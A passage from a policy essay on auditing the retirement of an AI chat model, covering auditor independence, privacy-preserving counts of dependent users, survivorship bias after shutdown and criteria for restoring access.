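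If OpenAI publishes a usage share for GPT-5.6, an auditor should also ask for the figures from before 7 October, when OpenAI began moving ordinary chat to GPT-6. That move would tend to lower GPT-5.6's share, as the change of default lowered GPT-4o's.

The replacement test is the most urgent part of the audit. Before the shutdown, OpenAI could still run GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 on the same set of critical cases, using ChatGPT's own settings, and save both sets of answers. If a user reports in February that the new model misreads a medicine label, staff could then check whether the old one read it correctly. After the shutdown, staff could still look for people who need GPT-5.6, but some of them would have left by then.

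### Who could do the audit

An internal reviewer is the easiest auditor to arrange and knows where the data is. The reviewer should work outside the team that wants to retire the model and have the power to delay the shutdown. Without that power, a reviewer who finds thirty people in trouble a week before the shutdown can only record the problem. Internal reviewers also depend on the company for their salary, so they may hesitate to call a retirement careless when it saves $200,000 a month.

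Outside evaluators are more independent, but they can only examine what the company lets them see. They should agree in advance to publish their conclusions and list the evidence the company withheld. Otherwise a favourable summary might be based only on fields 1 and 8. Disability organisations would be good partners for the audit because they can judge whether the test cases resemble real life.

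A regulator could demand documents and compare companies if the law let it. It would probably be too slow to review every model, because companies announce replacements for some models only two months after release. It could instead ask every company to file a short notice, as the FDA does, and investigate a few. Publishing letters to companies that failed to file would cost little, and might matter more than a small fine to a company with a reputation to protect.

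Privacy limits all three. Google publishes how often web features appear, but for privacy reasons only its employees can see the data linking those features to web addresses. Conversations are far more sensitive than web addresses, but an auditor rarely needs to read them. The auditor can define a use, have the company run the search and receive only the counts, as Shao and colleagues did when they wrote questions for Anthropic to run.

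The auditor can check whether the search works by planting invented cases in the data. Suppose the auditor adds 100 conversations in which people with unclear speech ask for help, and the company's search finds 60 of them. If it also finds 30 real cases, the true number is probably about 50. Real speech may be harder to recognise than the invented examples, in which case the true number is higher. The company would label the planted conversations so that it could remove them from its statistics.

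Small counts are a harder problem, because a filter that hides groups below 50 would hide these 30 people. An internal reviewer could see the exact number and tell outsiders only that it was between 1 and 49. That would be enough to show the company had found people it needed to contact.

### Looking for harm after the shutdown

Usage data becomes less reliable after a model is retired, because people the replacement doesn't work for may stop using the service. Suppose 200 people depended on the old model. Six months later, 120 of them still use the service, and 90 percent of those say in a survey that the replacement works. The company could report a 90 percent success rate. But if the other 80 left because the replacement didn't work for them, it works for only 108 of the 200, or 54 percent.

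To avoid this mistake, the company has to recruit people for follow-up before the shutdown. It can ask users known to be dependent for permission to contact them later, and for a phone number or the name of a carer in case they stop using the app. It should call after a week, when the old routine has just broken, and again after three months. A final call after a year would cover people whose needs arise once a year. An outside evaluator might get franker answers than the company, especially from people hoping for an exception.

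The interviewer should ask what people did instead. One person may have switched to a rival's model and be happy with it. Another may say that everything is fine because their daughter now calls the pharmacy for them. The daughter's time and her parent's privacy are both losses caused by retiring the model.

A small number of calls can't rule out serious harm. If the company reaches 60 people and none reports any, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 5 percent, by the rule of three. The calls will also miss anyone the company didn't identify. Speech therapists, patient groups and charities may hear from some of these people, so the company should give those organisations an address for reports and keep it open for a year.

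Some of the harm people report will have causes other than the retirement. A person with a progressive illness might have struggled more over time even with the old model. The auditor can ask for an example of the task that now fails and run it on the replacement. If the company kept the old model's weights or its answers to similar cases, the auditor can also check whether the old model did any better.

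The company should decide before the shutdown which audit results would make it restore access. One confirmed case of a person losing their main way of communicating might be enough to restore that person's access within a day. A dozen such cases would suggest that the search for people who depend on the model had failed, and the company should then reopen the old model to anyone who asks while it searches again.
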